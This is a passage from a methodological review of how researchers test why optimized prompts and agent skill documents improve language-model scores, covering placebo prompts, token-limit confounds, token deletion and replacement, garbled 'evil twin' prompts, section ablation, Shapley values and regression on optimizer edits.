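To check that the prompts were irrelevant, the researchers compared embeddings of the prompts with embeddings of the task descriptions. The similarity was about as low as for random unrelated text. This rules out a shared subject, but the prompts could still contain relevant instructions. An instruction to answer briefly, for example, would also have low similarity to a description of a mathematics benchmark.

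The same allegories could steer a model toward a particular option. In one prompt, only the first breath in a cold cave leaves a visible cloud, and when options appear, "the first one is the only presence felt". With such prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer. The model was probably responding to the metaphor's meaning.

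### The 256-token limit

An instruction to be brief would have been especially useful here, because the experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. A model still reasoning at that point would not have given an answer.

The scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fit this explanation. Two of the standard prompts call for long responses. Analogical prompting has the model recall similar problems first, and step-back prompting has it state a general principle. Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.3% with analogical prompting and 54.1% with step-back prompting. It scored 83.1% with "think step by step" and 92.0% with the irrelevant prompt, which includes "Keep your words minimal and heavy." On OpenBookQA, whose simple science questions need little working, the irrelevant prompt did no better than the best standard prompts.

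Scores from other sources also suggest that the limit lowered scores with the standard prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 75.5% on GSM8K for the 7B base model, before any training to follow instructions. In *Spurious Prompts*, the instruction-trained version scored between 45.1% and 77.0% with the standard prompts. Qwen's model card reports 86.1% for Qwen3.5-27B on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, presumably with far more room to reason. In *Spurious Prompts*, the model scored 41% to 49% on that test with the standard prompts and 67.1% with the irrelevant one. Much of the irrelevant prompt's apparent gain may therefore come from losing less to the limit.

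Differences in how the grader found the answers are a less likely cause, because Batorski and colleagues say they added the same "Final Answer:" rule to their handwritten prompts. However, a response cut off by the token limit never reaches that line. Batorski and colleagues do not report response lengths or how many responses hit the limit, so the size of the effect of these cutoffs is unknown. Han and Kim's experiment with a higher token limit shows that cutoffs can have a large effect.

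Rerunning the prompts with a higher limit would test this explanation directly. It would also help to add two controls, a plain instruction to answer in a few words and irrelevant prompts that no search had selected. The researchers used random, irrelevant prompts in the similarity check but published no accuracy for them.

### Gibberish, components and transfer

In another test, the search had to produce prompts made mostly of meaningless strings. On GPQA with Qwen3.5-27B, these scored 55.2% and the fluent irrelevant prompts scored 54.4%. The scores on this benchmark suggest a test set of about 90 questions, so the difference is less than one question. The gain evidently didn't require fluent storytelling. But the published gibberish prompt still contains readable instructions, including "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more". Both kinds of prompt call for brevity and a particular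 answer format, so this result also fits the explanation based on the token limit. Gibberish did not reproduce the steering toward option A, which fell from 99.7% to 56.7%.

The researchers also rebuilt a prompt for murder mysteries piece by piece, with Qwen3.5-0.8B as the reader. The output-format rule alone left accuracy near chance. Adding a duty, a tone of voice and a role raised it, two further parts lowered it, and a set of prohibitions then produced the largest rise. The researchers conclude that every part matters, but adding parts in one order does not show how removing each from the finished prompt would affect accuracy. The test set also seems to have only about 50 questions, and the full prompts averaged 59.2%, no better than the 60% from "think step by step".

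Prompt length is easier to rule out as the reason for beating PromptWizard, because PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long on average. This comparison does not cover response length.

OLMo-3-7B's prompts generally transferred poorly to other benchmarks and to the two smallest readers. Some failures probably come from the answer format. OLMo's prompt for MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, scored 14.2% on GSM8K with OLMo itself and 0.1% with Qwen3.5-0.8B, presumably because it instructs the model to answer with a letter, while GSM8K's answers are numbers. OLMo's prompt for MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, scored 84.8% on GSM8K, close to the 89.7% scored by the prompt found for GSM8K.

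Moving a prompt to another model on the same benchmark gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-0.8B did about as well on MATH500 with OLMo's prompts as with its own (23.7% vs. 24.7%), but much worse on GSM8K (37.8% vs. 53.2%). However, the two smallest models on average did no better with their own irrelevant prompts than with the best standard prompt, so there was little gain for the transfer to remove. Exchanging prompts between OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that did gain, would be a more informative test.

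## Deleting and replacing tokens

A placebo replaces the whole text at once, so it cannot show which words matter. Token-level experiments change one small piece at a time. The simplest of them is leave-one-out: the researcher deletes one token, scores the reader, restores the token and moves on to the next. The importance of token i is the score lost without it:

Δᵢ = S(x) − S(x without token i)

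Greedy pruning repeats this process. It tries every single deletion, keeps the shortened text that works best, and starts again from that text until every further deletion makes the text work less well. Replacing a token instead of deleting it keeps the text's length and leaves the other tokens in place. A test can swap each token for the "unknown" token, a placeholder for text that the vocabulary does not cover, or try many real tokens in each position, which takes more compute.

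| Method | Edited texts for n tokens | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n | 10 | 1,000 |
| Greedy pruning down to one token | n(n+1)/2 − 1 | 54 | 500,499 |
| Replacement by the "unknown" token | n | 10 | 1,000 |
| Replacement by 10,000 real tokens | 10,000n | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

To measure a task score, the reader model has to attempt every task with every edited text. With 200 tasks, leave-one-out takes 2,000 model calls for a ten-token prompt and 200,000 for a 1,000-token skill document. Greedy pruning of that document could take 100 million calls.

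Noise is another obstacle. If a 1,000-token document adds 8 points, the average token adds less than a hundredth of a point, far too little to detect with a few hundred tasks. Two of the most detailed studies therefore used short prompts and measured how well an edited prompt reproduces the model's original output, which is easier to measure than a task score.

### Garbled twins of ordinary prompts

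*Prompts have evil twins* measures how far a garbled twin p is from the ordinary prompt p* by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

d(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p)]

Here P(r | p) is the probability that the model answers prompt p with response r, and the average is over responses to the original prompt. The divergence is zero if both prompts give the same distribution of responses. The researchers estimated it from 100 sampled responses. Since the first term does not depend on p, the best p is the prompt that makes those 100 responses most likely, and GCG can search for it.

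They did this with Vicuna-7B on 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same responses and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a string of word fragments ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical response to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the garbled string than after the prompt itself, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. The factors are large because small differences multiply over the tokens in a response.

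The comparison favors the search, which minimized the divergence directly, while GPT-4 saw only the responses. The search also benefited from GPT-4's suggestions, beating GPT-4 on 92% of the prompts when it started from GPT-4's wording but on only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

The researchers tried to make the twins more readable in two ways. Adding a fluency penalty to the search produced fewer strange tokens, but the resulting prompts were further from the original than the unpenalized ones in 70% of comparisons. Removing about 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens, those that did not occur in an English corpus, did not significantly change the divergence. The original prompt is fluent and has a divergence of zero, so the search failed to find fluent prompts that work as well, which does not mean that fluent language is worse at producing the responses.

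Two further tests examined what the twins depend on. In one, the researchers shuffled the tokens of each twin and of the original prompt, and compared how much the responses changed. With the Pythia models, shuffling the original prompt changed the responses more than shuffling its twin did in virtually every pair. This happened in only 25% of pairs with Mistral-7B, and in 39% to 52% with Vicuna, depending on how the search had started.

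The other test replaced each of the first six tokens with the "unknown" token. Replacing a token generally changed the responses more for the twins than for the ordinary prompts, even though the twins look like a few meaningful words surrounded by noise that could be replaced without effect.

The twins also worked on other models. The researchers gave the 100 Vicuna twins to 14 models and had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating on 71 twins, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Many twins contain readable clues, such as "aerate soil" in the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil", so these results do not show that the models share the same quirks.

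Within the Pythia family, twins transferred well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger. Deng and colleagues found the opposite with gibberish prompts for classification, so there seems to be no general rule about how model size affects transfer.

### Fillers, keywords and the last token

*Evil twins are not that evil* examines individual tokens more closely. The researchers had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that each made the model write exactly the same continuation as one of the passages. They analyzed 208 prompts that did.

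Greedy pruning shortened 73.2% of these prompts by an average of 2.6 tokens without changing the continuation. The surplus tokens are probably there because the search had to fill ten positions even when fewer would have worked. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained. In five other models, the share of prompts that could be shortened ranged from 27% to 86%.

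Pruning hardly ever removed the last token, and replacing it almost always ruined the continuation. The model starts writing immediately after this token, so it usually leads naturally into the output. One prompt ends with "pursuing Somerset where", and the model continues "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London." Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the garbled prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary text. The last token of an optimized prompt may matter less in practice, because a question or other text usually comes between the prompt and the answer.

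The researchers then replaced each token in the pruned prompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in turn. For 76.4% of tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303, but the median was 15. Tokens with many substitutes act as fillers. Deleting one changes the output, but a number, a surname or a word fragment can often take its place. Keywords have few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

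Some replacements changed the output to match the meaning of the new word. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. Garbled prompts therefore seem to work at least partly through the ordinary meanings of their words.

The four researchers also labeled tokens as important or unimportant by eye. The tokens they labeled important had a median of 2 substitutes, and the others had a median of 35. The 35 comes from the detailed results; the main text gives 15, which is the median for all tokens. All four agreed 63% of the time on a sample of 50 tokens. They could see the continuation while labeling, so their labels don't show that people can predict what a garbled prompt will do.

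Many tokens can be deleted from ordinary text too. The same pruning procedure removed 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, so this property does not make a text unusual.

### Why the replacement tests seem to disagree

*Prompts have evil twins* reports that garbled prompts depend heavily on their individual tokens, yet *Evil twins are not that evil* found substitutes for three quarters of the tokens. Both results can be true. The median number of substitutes was 15, so for half of the tokens, at least 9,985 of the 10,000 alternatives changed the output. A replacement picked at random would preserve the continuation only about 3% of the time. Testing only one replacement per token therefore cannot distinguish filler from keywords.

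The "unknown" token may be an especially bad replacement. Most current tokenizers can represent any text with smaller pieces, so this token rarely appears in training. The measures also differ, because KL divergence reflects any shift in probabilities, while the substitute counts reflect only shifts large enough to change the continuation.

Neither study measured a gain. An edit can change the wording of an answer without making it wrong, which leaves the whole gain intact, or it can change one digit and make a right answer wrong. The distinction between fillers and keywords may well apply to prompts optimized for a task, but the percentages don't measure how much of the gain is retained.

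### Deletion measured by task accuracy

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, deleted tokens from ten-token AutoPrompt prompts and measured accuracy. RoBERTa had to judge whether one passage implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On the CommitmentBank dataset, four learned prompts averaged 68.3%. No single token was decisive, as deleting one reduced accuracy to between 59.4% and 65.6%, depending on its position. Deleting the last seven reduced it to 51.3%. The blank RoBERTa fills in comes before the learned tokens in this setup, so none of them leads directly into the answer. The scores imply a test set of only 56 items, so the differences between positions may be noise.

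On the larger MNLI dataset, deleting one token left accuracy between 36.6% and 37.9%, compared with 37.7% for the full prompts. These small changes don't show that the prompts are robust, because guessing among three answers would score about 33% and the full prompts had almost no gain over that to lose. Ishibashi and colleagues reported each loss as a fraction of the whole score, which hides this problem.

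Deletion can also improve a prompt. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) gives an example with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on arithmetic word problems. The model scored 17.7% with no prompt and 81.5% with a fluent request to work step by step and make sure of the right answer. Pruning made the request ungrammatical ("Let's work out step by step sure we right answer"), but the score rose to 86.7%, a retained gain of 1.08.

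They turned this into an optimizer called PromptQuine. It starts with a prompt made of solved examples, deletes one to four random tokens from each of several copies, and repeats the process with the best copies. Across six classification datasets, PromptQuine raised the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 69.6% to 77.5% on held-out test items, while removing about half the tokens. Promptbreeder, which has a language model rewrite the instructions, reached 75.8%.

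The pruned prompts look incoherent but still contain some information about the task. Many retain names of the possible answers, such as "Sports" or "Business" for news articles, and also deleting these names lowered accuracy slightly on average.

Wang and colleagues also compared two simpler pruning rules, and the share of tokens removed depended on the rule. The exhaustive rule tested every possible deletion at each step and accepted only the one that raised the score most. It stopped after removing 8.7% of the tokens, with an average accuracy of 75.3%. The left-to-right rule went through the prompt in order and accepted any deletion that kept the score close to the best so far. It removed 60.2% and reached 74.8%. On news articles, the exhaustive rule took 25.7 hours and the left-to-right rule took 12 minutes. When the researchers randomized the order of the deletions, different runs produced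 different prompts and scores. Pruning thus finds one shorter text that works, and other sets of tokens might work just as well. Because pruning selects texts by their scores, the result also needs to be checked on a fresh test set, as with any other search.

An incoherent text may even carry nearly all the content of a fluent one. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of short passages from which Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could reconstruct the originals. They then asked various models ordinary questions about the garbled passages. As a control, they used the starting point of the search, which was the original passage with its words shuffled and exclamation marks inserted. These are the average scores for five models that played no part in the search:

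| Questions about | Original passage | Garbled passage | Shuffled passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 54% | 27% |

The shuffled passages contain all the original words, so keywords alone cannot explain why the garbled versions did better. The search seems to have restored some of the connections between words that shuffling destroyed, in a form that other models could use. So the fact that a text looks strange is weak evidence that it relies on the quirks of one model.

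### Unfamiliar inputs

Deleting a token removes information, but it also gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on, such as a sentence with a gap in it. Either effect could lower the score. Ishibashi and colleagues found that deleting a single punctuation mark from a hand-written template cut the accuracy of fine-tuned RoBERTa models on MNLI from 65.5% to 55.4%. The mark carries very little information about the task, but it appeared in every fine-tuning example, so accuracy probably fell because the input without it was unfamiliar.

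Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a particular model's output changes after a deletion, the deletion caused the change. The problem is that the model never learned how to respond to inputs with deleted tokens, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random values its parameters had before training. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but to some extent it does not.

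To measure the effect, they removed the same random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in five ways. They cut the tokens out, replaced them with a "mask" token, set their embeddings to zero, blocked the model's attention to them, or averaged the model's predictions over words that another model proposed for the gaps. Because the missing tokens were the same each time, differences in accuracy came from the method of removal. The mask token and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower than with the best method when tokens were cut out, and up to 10.5 points lower when their embeddings were set to zero. A loss of a few points after deletion could therefore come entirely from how the tokens were removed, rather than from what they contributed to the text.

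Hase and colleagues solve the problem by also training the model on inputs with most of their tokens missing. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy on the damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points, and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. But it is not much use for testing why optimized text helps a particular model, because retraining produces a different model. Replacing tokens with a mask token is not an option for most generative models either, since their training didn't include one.

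A more practical check is to fill each gap with several different real tokens, and to delete the same number of tokens from a hand-written prompt with a similar gain. If the optimized and hand-written prompts lose about the same amount of their gain, the gaps may be responsible. The objection applies most strongly to fluent text such as GEPA's prompts, because a garbled prompt is already unfamiliar before any tokens are deleted.

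Unfamiliar inputs can also make a deletion look harmless when it has removed something essential. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a model's input as long as its answer stayed the same. In one example, the question was what Tesla had spent Astor's money on, and the model was given a passage that contained the answer. The deletions reduced the question to "did", but the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

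People could not do this. Crowd workers' scores on reading-comprehension questions fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones. In another example, the first word removed was "Broncos", from a question about where the Broncos practiced. Without it, a reader can't tell which team is meant, but the model's answer did not change. Feng and colleagues attribute such results to overconfidence, since the models had not been trained to be unsure about nonsense.

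These were small models from before 2018, and the experiments deleted words from questions rather than instructions, but the warning also applies to optimized text. If deleting a word does not lower the score, the model being tested did not need it for those tasks, but a person or another model may still need it.

### Redundant tokens

Leave-one-out also fails when two tokens do the same job. Suppose a and b are 1 if a token is present and 0 if it is absent, and the benefit of the text is

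F = min(a + b, 1)

With both tokens present, F is 1. Deleting either one leaves F at 1, so leave-one-out gives both tokens an importance of zero. Deleting both reduces F to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show that single deletions can miss inputs that matter. The same may happen with optimized prompts, which often contain repetition. If two sentences tell the model to put its final answer in a box, removing either may not lower the score, even if the whole gain comes from that instruction.

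The opposite error occurs when the text works only if both tokens are present, so that F = min(a, b). Deleting either one then destroys the whole benefit, and the two importance scores add up to twice the actual gain. A simple check is to compare the sum of the single-token losses with the loss from removing all the tokens together. A large difference means that the tokens interact and their individual scores cannot be read as shares of the gain. A match does not rule out interactions, because redundancy among some tokens can cancel joint dependence among others.

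Greedy pruning handles redundancy better, but its result depends on the order of deletion. In the example with min(a + b, 1), deleting either token first leaves the value unchanged and makes the other token essential. Feng and colleagues saw similar shifts in a real model. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after just one other word was deleted.

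Testing every pair of tokens would reveal redundancy between two of them, but a text of n tokens requires n(n − 1)/2 edited versions. That is 45 for a ten-token prompt and 499,500 for a 1,000-token document, and the test would miss an instruction that appears three times. Shapley values, which average a token's effect over every order of adding the tokens, would give a and b half the credit each, but computing them exactly takes even more computation. For long, readable texts, it is more practical to find all the passages that state the same instruction and delete them together.

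## Removing sections and instructions from long texts

Testing every token is impractical for most texts that optimizers now produce. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195 in an experiment on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Skill documents are often longer. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, which have a median of 285 lines and ten main headings each.

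Component ablation removes whole sections or instructions instead of single tokens. If a 1,000-token document has ten components, removing one component at a time takes a hundredth as many model calls as removing one token at a time. The average effect of each removal is also a hundred times larger, though it may still be small. The shortened text usually reads like ordinary prose, so the model is less likely to fail just because the input is unfamiliar.

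### Dividing the text

Most long prompts and skills mix a few kinds of material: a role ("you are a data analyst"), task rules, domain facts, worked examples and output rules. In a survey of skill files, *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found step-by-step instructions in 49%, rules in 39%, examples in 18%, domain knowledge in 14% and a persona in only 1%.

Researchers should divide the text before they see any results. Otherwise they could draw the boundaries around whichever sentences happened to produce a large difference.

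1. Label each sentence by its function, whatever heading it appears under. Keep output rules separate from task rules, because they can explain much of a gain. Giummarra and colleagues, for example, trace GEPA's gain on competition mathematics partly to rules such as giving exact values instead of decimals.
2. Put all statements of the same instruction in one component.
3. Check that the text still makes sense without each component and contains no references to a missing example.
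4. Decide what will take the component's place. Deleting it tests whether the text needs it. Restoring the starting prompt's wording tests whether the search improved it. Irrelevant filler controls for length.
5. Write down the planned comparisons before running them.

### Removing, adding and averaging

Suppose a prompt includes an instruction to write down intermediate results and another on how to check them. Neither helps alone, but together they add 8 points. As with two tokens that work only together, leave-one-out counts the gain twice, because removing either instruction loses all 8 points. Adding each instruction separately to the baseline shows no gain. If the researcher adds them in sequence, the whole gain is attributed to whichever comes second.

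The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over these orders. In this example there are two. Each instruction contributes 0 points when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is (0 + 8)/2 = 4. For a set N of n components, the value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [S(C ∪ {i}) − S(C)]

The sum runs over every subset C of the other components, including the empty one. S(C) is the reader's score with only the components in C present, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of C come before i. The values of all components add up to the full text's score minus the score with no components.

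Two redundant instructions worth 8 points together would also get a Shapley value of 4 each. Shapley values therefore don't show whether two components depend on each other or duplicate each other, and telling these cases apart requires the scores of the separate subsets. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) found a duplicated pair in a real optimized spreadsheet skill, where removing either part barely changed the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

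Calculating exact Shapley values for n components requires scoring all 2ⁿ subsets, which is 32 for five components and 1,024 for ten. For longer texts, researchers estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which components can be added. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five handwritten sections of an agent's prompt, with Llama-3.1-8B answering 100 HotpotQA questions. The F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answer and the answer key, was 4.7 with no sections and 21.0 with all five, a gain of 16.3 points. The table shows how much credit each section gets, with the first two columns calculated from Liu's scores.

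| Section | Added alone | Lost when removed from the full prompt | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool instructions | +23.7 | +18.3 | +17.7 |
| Structured reasoning | +5.2 | +6.8 | +2.8 |
| Reflection | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Memory | +2.8 | −4.4 | −1.6 |
| Planning | −3.7 | −0.3 | −2.9 |
| Sum | +28.3 | +20.4 | +16.4 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the gain, apart from rounding. The tool instructions include the command for submitting an answer, so part of their large value comes from an output rule.

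The memory section seems to help on its own, and its apparent harm in the full prompt was probably noise. When Liu ran the main combinations ten times, the full prompt averaged 17.7 with the memory section and 17.0 without it. Even an exact Shapley value can be unreliable if the scores it averages are noisy.

The order in which sections were added also mattered in the ten runs. Adding reflection to the tool instructions lowered the average score from 23.3 to 19.3, but adding it when structured reasoning was also present raised the score slightly, from 21.5 to 22.0. A researcher who added one section at a time could therefore conclude either that reflection helps or that it hurts, depending on the order.

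Regression is another way to summarize many combinations. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) tested 8,192 combinations of instructions and solved examples placed before the question "3+2=". A regression that added up each component's separate effect explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's scores and 77% in GPT-OSS-20B's. Adding terms for pairs of components can capture some of the rest, but estimating them takes more data. With Liu's 32 scores, adding all ten pairs made the regression worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit.

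Adding components to a fixed text is different from rerunning the optimizer with a smaller limit. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) describes an optimizer that sorts a model's mistakes into categories and writes one block of advice for each common category. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 72.5% with the starting prompt, 78.4% with three blocks, 79.7% with five and 79.5% with ten. Three blocks seem to give most of the benefit. However, the optimizer wrote new advice for each setting, and the scores come from the same problems that supplied the mistakes. The comparison therefore helps in choosing a setting for the optimizer, but it does not show which blocks of a finished prompt matter.

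### Deleting and reverting parts of an optimized prompt

*From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) describes SAPO, an optimizer that divides a prompt into role, context, tasks and output format. A language model compares the prompt's five best and five worst results, identifies the weak segments and rewrites mainly those. Across five benchmarks, SAPO's prompts raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score from 68.9 to 81.9 and GPT-4o-mini's from 70.7 to 82.8.

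The researchers then edited one segment of the finished prompts at a time. They deleted the role and the output format, but put the tasks and context back to their starting wording. These are the changes in score, in points:

| Benchmark | Role deleted | Tasks reverted | Context reverted | Output format deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | +2.1 | −6.4 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
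| TweetEval (classifying tweets) | −7.4 | −3.9 | −1.6 | −8.4 |
| XSUM (summaries) | −1.0 | −8.1 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| CommonGen (writing sentences) | −0.2 | −5.5 | −0.1 | −5.2 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | −8.0 | −28.0 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Average | −2.9 | −10.4 | −0.3 | −3.5 |

Kulin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from the improved task instructions. The large loss on GSM8K supports this, but the columns are not directly comparable. The near-zero result for context shows that the search hardly improved that segment, but does not show whether the prompt needs it. The context segment can even contain the input slot, without which the model would have no question to answer.

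The losses also can't be read as shares of the gain, because one loss is larger than the whole gain whichever of their two models Kulin and colleagues used for this test, which they do not name. Reverting the tasks lowered the score by 28.0 points on GSM8K, where GPT-4o-mini had gained 11.1, and by 8.1 points on XSUM, where GPT-3.5-Turbo had gained 5.1. The old task wording may fit badly with the other, rewritten segments, so the mixture does worse than the original prompt.

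Deleting the role segment improved the score by about 2 points on SQuADv2, and deleting the output format segment did the same on GSM8K. An optimizer can easily keep a harmful segment, because it accepts a new prompt when the whole prompt scores better on the validation set, and a good change to the task instructions can outweigh a bad one elsewhere. But the results have no error bars, so these two improvements may be noise.

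### Crossed deletions in data-science skills

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* tests two components together, so it can measure how they interact. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. Nobody edited the skills or selected them by score. Each had a short section on when to use it, a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes. The sections were self-contained, so a program could delete them without leaving broken references.

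Nine model configurations attempted each of 56 tasks three times under each of five conditions, for a total of 7,560 runs. A placebo condition added 1,512 runs, using a skill about office supplies matched to within 1% of the full skill's length.

| Text added to the task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Core procedure | 67.5% |
| Core procedure and examples | 68.5% |
| Core procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
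| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Placebo of equal length | 66.9% |

The examples added 1.0 point without the notes and 0.2 points with them, so the interaction is −0.8 points. These figures give little sign that a useful section and a harmful one canceled each other out in the full skill. The full skill scored 0.6 points higher than the placebo, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +3.4. As with SkillCenter's retrieved skills, there was no clear benefit over irrelevant text, so there was no clear gain to attribute to individual sections.

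The experiment could have missed effects of 1 to 3 points, partly because 39 of the 56 tasks were either very easy or very hard for the models without a skill. The averages also hide changes in both directions. Adding the reference notes to the core procedure lowered the pass rate by only 0.2 points, but it turned 14 passes into failures, so about 13 failures must have become passes. One of the new failures was on a task that required filling in missing ages with the median. The model instead copied the previous row's value, as recommended in the notes.

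The notes may not have caused all of these changes, because in 6.6% of cases, three attempts with the same prompt gave both passes and failures. Identifying tasks on which a component really helps or hurts requires more repetition than this.

### Effects that cancel in the average

*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each rule in an agent's library on each task separately. The agents work in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps, including email, shopping and payments. GPT-5.1's library had 103 short rules that a language model had written based on earlier attempts.

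The researchers made 12 random versions of the library, keeping each rule with a probability of 0.4, and ran the agent on 15 development tasks with each version. The estimated effect of a rule on a task is the success rate with the rule minus the success rate without it. Because the other rules also vary at random, the estimate averages over many combinations of them, much as a Shapley value does. These 180 runs provide estimates for every rule, whereas removing one rule at a time would require 103 edited libraries.

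One rule required the agent to check that names in notes matched contacts unambiguously before requesting payments. On average, the rule changed the success rate by −0.03, or 3 percentage points. Its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, where the check caught real ambiguities, and −0.67 on some tasks that needed only one app, where the agent spent effort on irrelevant contacts. If these estimates are right, a researcher who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the rule does nothing.

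However, the estimates for single tasks are very noisy. Each one compares about five runs with the rule and seven without it, so its standard error can be as large as 0.29. With an error that large, an estimate of −0.67 is only 2.3 standard errors from zero, and noise alone would produce about 30 estimates at least that extreme among the 1,545 pairs of rules and tasks. The researchers also report that over 90% of the rules had effects that varied by more than 0.40 between tasks, but their own simulation shows that practically every rule would vary that much by chance.

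Results on new tasks are better evidence. For each new task, the researchers predicted each rule's effect by averaging its estimates from the eight most similar development tasks, then left out the rules with clearly negative predictions. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate on 168 tasks from 69.9% to 77.4%. Leaving out the rules with the most positive predictions instead lowered performance by 4.7 points, so the gain did not come just from shortening the library. The estimates seem to be informative, even though those for any one rule are unreliable. Shuffling each rule's estimates among the development tasks would be a further check, since it would keep the rule's average but remove the match between rules and tasks.

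An average near zero can therefore mean that a component has no effect, that its effects cancel out, or that the experiment is too small to tell. To tell these apart, researchers can define task types in advance, run each type many times, and confirm any differences on new tasks. Wang and colleagues calculate that using 30 random libraries, instead of the 12 in their experiment, would raise the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 on a single task from 38.5% to 80%.

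### Learning from the edits optimizers make

Optimizers record thousands of edits and the scores that followed them, which researchers can analyze without running new experiments. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* uses 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2, across five models and five groups of tasks. It compares the change in accuracy after edits that increased a given feature, such as the number of step words, with the change after edits that did not.

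A simple comparison would be misleading because optimizers do not choose edits at random. If an optimizer tends to add warnings to prompts that are already doing badly, warnings will seem to cause bad results. Propensity adjustment tries to correct for this. A statistical model first estimates e(X), the probability that an edit adds the feature given measured facts X, such as the old prompt's length and accuracy, the model and the dataset. Edits that added the feature are then weighted in proportion to 1/e(X), and edits that did not are weighted in proportion to 1/(1 − e(X)).

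Suppose 80% of edits to long prompts add a warning. Each edit with a warning gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each edit without one gets 1/0.2 = 5. The two groups then have the same total weight. Weighting the edits in every situation this way should make those with and without warnings similar in everything that X includes.

The clearest results concern added clutter and instructions:

- Edits that GPT-4o rated as adding irrelevant or redundant information went with a 6.0-point worse change in accuracy on sequential tasks, a group that in practice contains one dataset, about joining the last letters of words.
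- Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" went with a 10.3-point worse change on mathematics, mostly because of one of the two datasets.

Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Edits that made prompts more complex also tended to go with worse results on mathematics and on questions that require several facts, but this broader pattern did not remain significant. The evidence also depends on how the researchers measured complexity. On the last-letters task, higher ratings for clutter went with worse results, but higher word counts went with results that were 9.7 points better.

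More step-by-step wording, such as "step", "first" and "then", was associated with better results on sequential tasks (7.5 points) and logic (4.5), but worse results on multi-fact questions (−5.1) and mathematics (−4.4). The study treats these differences as exploratory.

Weighting can balance only the variables the researchers measured (X). These do not include the optimizer's earlier failures, which may influence both the edit and the next score. Optimizers also tend to change several things at once, so an effect that seems to come from step words may come from examples added in the same edit. In a removal experiment, the researcher decides which part to remove and leaves the rest unchanged, so the optimizer's reasons for adding that part cannot distort the comparison.

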